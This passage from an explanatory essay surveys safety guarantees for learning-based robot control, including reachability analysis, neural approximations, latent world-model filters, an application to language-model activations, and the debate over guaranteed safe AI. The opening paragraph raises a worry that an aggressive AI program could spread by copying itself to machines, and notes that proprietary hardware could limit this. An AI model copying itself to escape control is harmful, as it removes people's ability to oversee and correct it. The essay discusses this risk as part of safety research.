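His other point was about whether developers should share AI programs openly. Eckersley worried that, under strong evolutionary pressures, an aggressive program could become dominant and reproduce rapidly. Gillula therefore thought that sharing a program might be less risky if it ran only on proprietary hardware instead of commodity hardware. Such a program would presumably have far fewer machines to copy itself to. The protection would last only as long as nobody adapted the program to run on ordinary machines or reproduced the hardware.

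Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, took part in the conversation, and in their agenda Amodei and colleagues thanked him for discussions and comments. Gillula and Amodei's group therefore had a mutual acquaintance in the spring of 2016. But Open Philanthropy's notes are mostly about computer security, governance and the AI research field, and do not mention Gillula's thesis, robots or reachability analysis.

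## What do the guarantees offer beyond small robots?

The quadrotor in the altitude experiments had a state of two numbers, flew in a room full of tracking cameras and could fail in only a few ways. Those conditions made it easier to satisfy the assumptions behind the safety proof:

- The controller can measure the whole state.
- The model describes how the state changes, apart from the disturbance.
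- The disturbance stays within its bound.
- The designer has written down the failure set in advance.
- The robot starts inside the safe set.

### What happens when an assumption is false

Suppose the altimeter on the falling quadrotor reads 20 cm too high. The backup controller waits to brake until the measured height equals the stopping distance, but by then the true height is 20 cm less. With worst-case braking of 3 m/s², the quadrotor hits the floor at the square root of 2 × 3 × 0.2, or about 1.1 m/s. A designer who knows the maximum sensor error can add it to the stopping distance as a margin.

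The disturbance term can cover a force that the model misjudges, but a missing variable is harder to deal with. If the quadrotor carries a load on a string, two flights with the same altitude and vertical speed can continue differently, depending on how the load is swinging. The designer then has to add the swing to the state or widen the disturbance bound to cover the worst swing. In the fan experiment, the quadrotor hit the ground because the bound was too small.

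Flight data can show that a disturbance bound is too small, but not that the designer left something out of the failure set. If the failure set contains the floor but not people, and someone leans over the quadrotor as it nears the floor, the backup controller will still apply full thrust.

A robot that starts outside the safe set has no safety guarantee. The backup controller may still keep it safe, since the real disturbance is usually milder than the worst case.

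Some learning methods avoid most of these assumptions but also lose the guarantee. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the knowledge different methods require with the guarantees they can provide. Model-free reinforcement learning requires no knowledge of the dynamics, and the paper lists its intrinsic guarantees as "none".

### The cost of another variable

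Adding variables to the state makes the model more realistic but the safe set much harder to compute. With 100 grid points per variable, 3 variables need a million points, 6 need 10¹² (8 terabytes at 8 bytes per point), and a full 12-variable quadrotor needs 10²⁴. A coarser grid doesn't help much, because even with 10 points per variable, 12 variables need 10¹² points, and in a room 5 m wide the points would be about half a metre apart.

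*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reported that engineers had deployed grid methods on systems with at most six variables. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, February 2026) still put the usual limit at fewer than six.

One way round this is to split the system into parts. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, used this approach for a simulated quadrotor with 10 variables. They assumed it stayed close to hovering, so that its movements in the three directions hardly affected each other. They could then split it into a four-variable system for each horizontal direction and a two-variable system for the vertical.

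With 50 points per variable, the undivided grid would have had about 10¹⁷ points. At their estimate of a thousandth of a second per point, the computation would have taken about 3 million years. After the split, it took two to three hours on a 2015 laptop. Herbert and colleagues then sped up updates by starting each new computation from the previous safety value function V and using a coarse grid before a fine one. When the disturbance bound changed, updating the safe set took about two minutes.

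The results are exact only if the parts are independent, or if each part's equations use only its own variables. A quadrotor doing flips doesn't meet either condition, because its tilt then strongly affects its height as well as its sideways motion. A pillar in the middle of the room is also hard to handle, because whether the quadrotor hits it depends on both horizontal positions.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

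DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, uses a neural network to calculate V instead of looking it up in a table. Training picks random states and times and adjusts the network until the two sides of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation nearly match there, so it doesn't need correct values computed in advance. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the memory and training DeepReach needs depend mainly on how complicated V is, rather than on the number of variables.

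But the exact proof no longer holds, because the two sides only nearly match. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, point out that the network gives the true V only if the error is zero everywhere, which doesn't happen in practice. If V is too low, the backup controller interrupts safe behaviour. If it is too high, the learning controller may keep control in an unsafe state. DeepReach's training penalises both kinds of error equally. In a simulated encounter between two aircraft, described by six variables, DeepReach's V was too high in about half of all states, although most of these errors were too small to make an unsafe state look safe.

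Givens and colleagues' method, ConDR, trains the network to put V slightly below its true value. An exact solution to this modified problem would never classify an unsafe state as safe, but the trained network is still an approximation. Givens and colleagues therefore measured collisions in flights that started in states known to be safe. When three variables described an encounter with a learned opponent, 21.5% of flights without a safety filter ended in a collision, compared with 4.0% using DeepReach and 0.4% using ConDR. When six variables described the same kind of encounter, ConDR's collision rate rose to 7.8%.

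On a quadrotor modeled with 13 variables, the collision rate was 8.5% without a filter, 8.1% with DeepReach and 5.2% with ConDR. Nobody can compute the true safe set for this system, so some flights may have started in states from which no controller could have avoided the obstacle.

Researchers have tested learned value functions on much larger systems. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on systems with up to 40 variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on systems with up to 80 variables. The largest systems in both papers are artificial networks whose correct answers are known.

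| Test | Variables | What the error rate measures | Range across methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, Lee and colleagues | 13 | Share of states classed as safe that fail | 0.14–3.7% |
| Artificial network, Lee and colleagues | 40 | Share of states classed as safe that fail | 0.25–6.6% |
| Artificial network, Feng and colleagues | 80 | Share of failing states classed as successful | 2.1–26% |

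The last row uses a different denominator, so its rates aren't comparable with the others. Lee and colleagues' equations also leave out the disturbance, which makes their problem easier than Gillula's.

A method can have a low average error and still make serious errors at the edge of the safe set, where the backup controller has to act. For the method with the 0.25% error rate, Lee and colleagues compared the learned boundary with the true one in 100 two-dimensional slices through the 40-dimensional state space. The learned boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72 slices and was missing entirely from 9.

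### Checking and repairing what the network learned

Engineers can check a learned function separately by simulating flights from random states that it classes as safe. If about 2,300 flights in a row succeed, they can conclude that at most 1% of such states lead to failure. If the true rate were higher, the chance of passing the test would be at most one in 10 billion. Feng and colleagues applied a statistical check with these limits to a 13-variable quadrotor that had to fly through a gate. Their network classed 3.73% of the state space as safe, and the check certified nearly all of that region, or 3.65% of the state space. Failure was unavoidable from most of the other states because gravity would soon have pulled the quadrotor past its speed limit.

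Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, including Tomlin, use a similar check in *From Global to Local* (2026) to certify a cautious safe set before operation. They then run further checks during operation to recover some of the states the set left out.

However, a learning controller doesn't visit states at random. If the states that lead to failure also earn a high reward, it may learn to visit them often, and a 1% failure rate among random states is then a poor guide to how often it will crash. GSOLR's exact proof avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on sampling states at random.

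Tonkens and colleagues try to restore the proof by using an approximate function as the starting point for a reachability computation, which corrects it until it describes a truly safe set. Their faster version updates only the regions that need correction. In tests on ground vehicles and quadcopters, the method adapted to new obstacles and unexpected wind while the robots were running. But the guarantee still needs a bound on the disturbance, and it applies only once the correction has finished. The method also goes back to computing on a grid, so it probably can't handle close to 40 variables.

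### Safety from camera images

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write down the state. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. A physical description of the state would need to include the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet.

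Nakamura and colleagues instead used a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the results of actions. It compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and then predicts how that list changes. A second network, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, identifies the failure set. The team then used reinforcement learning to approximate V for the latent states.

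Their filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered controller trained by imitation. This measured improvement doesn't prove anything about the real bag. They write that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only with respect to the data used to train the two networks. Their equation also averages over the world model's predictions, whereas Gillula's assumes the worst disturbance.

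The world model can be wrong in situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that it may then "hallucinate", predicting a future that would not happen, and that a filter relying on the prediction can fail.

Compressing the image can also remove the thing the robot has to avoid. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball moving through a maze with a block in it. The block appeared in the camera image, but the world model's latent state left it out. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

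Yet this filter had a valid statistical guarantee. Mootz and colleagues took 598 dangerous actions that they had kept out of training, gave each a danger score, and set the filter to refuse anything scoring at least as high as the 11th lowest. A new dangerous action from the same source then has at most a 2% chance of getting through. In tests, 1.8% of dangerous actions got through overall, but 15.3% of those where the block caused the danger did. The overall rate was still low because the walls caused most of the dangers. Adding a separate network, trained only on safety labels, reduced the rate for the block to 2.9%.

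*Latent Safety Filters* (2026), an earlier paper from Mootz's group, showed that no filter of this kind can work if the latent state discards something that affects safety, that grows unstable and that leaves no trace in later latent states. No certificate based on the latent state can then cover the real system.

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a whole sequence of actions. They measure the world model's errors on separate data and plan with enough margin to absorb them. The latent state then stays within the planned range with a chosen probability, provided that errors during use resemble those measured earlier. In a simulated task with a rope and an obstacle, their method avoided the obstacle in every trial, compared with 54% of trials for a planner with no safety constraints and 37% for a filter based on Nakamura and colleagues' approach.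 Nath and colleagues ran the filter themselves, so the comparison may partly reflect how well they tuned it.

Feng and colleagues' best results with images come from a small racing car, whose network used a 16,384-pixel overhead picture of the track. With the filter on, a physical car completed 10 laps without a collision, but it crashed three times on its first lap when the filter was off. In simulation, the filtered car had no collisions in 50 trials. These results are good evidence that the filter helps, though 50 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6%.

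### Language models

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability to a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The failure set consists of harmful responses, and a classifier trained on safety datasets estimates which activations correspond to them. The unsafe set contains the activations from which no available steering can prevent a harmful response.

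Some of the proof's assumptions are easier to satisfy here than on a robot. Developers can read the activations exactly and run the model to see what it does next. But there are far too many activations for a grid, so the calculation has to be approximate.

The failure set is an even bigger problem, because the harm a text does depends on who reads it and what they do with it. The same paragraph about drug doses could help a nurse or a poisoner. In a longer conversation, messages from users and text from websites also act as disturbances, and the only bound sure to hold for them is "any text at all". The paper's definition of the unsafe set includes no such disturbance. A warning before harmful text appears could still be useful, but it would be much weaker than the guarantee for the quadrotor.

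### Can anyone supply the world model?

In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending guarantees to advanced AI by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. GSOLR has a simple version of each: the equation of motion with its disturbance bound, the failure set, and the computation of V.

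Andrew Dickson objected in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) that proofs apply to models rather than to the physical world, and that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require an adequate model of the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is relative to its world model, and want the model to represent its own uncertainty. An inexact model can still be useful, as long as its disturbance bound covers what the model leaves out.

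This works only if a bound wide enough to be correct still leaves the system something safe to do. In the falling-quadrotor example, a bound above 4 m/s² left no safe states. An AI that advises people or negotiates with them may have a similar problem, because a bound that covers everything they might do in response could rule out every useful action. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for general-purpose systems. It is weaker for an AI with a narrow job in a well-understood setting, such as controlling a machine, where engineers can measure the disturbances and agree on what counts as failure.

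Software suits these guarantees especially well because engineers can define exactly what a program's instructions do and can write down a failure set, such as all crashes caused by memory errors. Researchers have proved that a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, meets its specification, though the work took about 20 person-years.

Even a proof about software assumes that the hardware works as its designers specified. If AI makes proofs easier to produce, engineers will still have to justify such assumptions. For a robot, that requires measurements like the ones Fisac and colleagues made with a scale and in flight.
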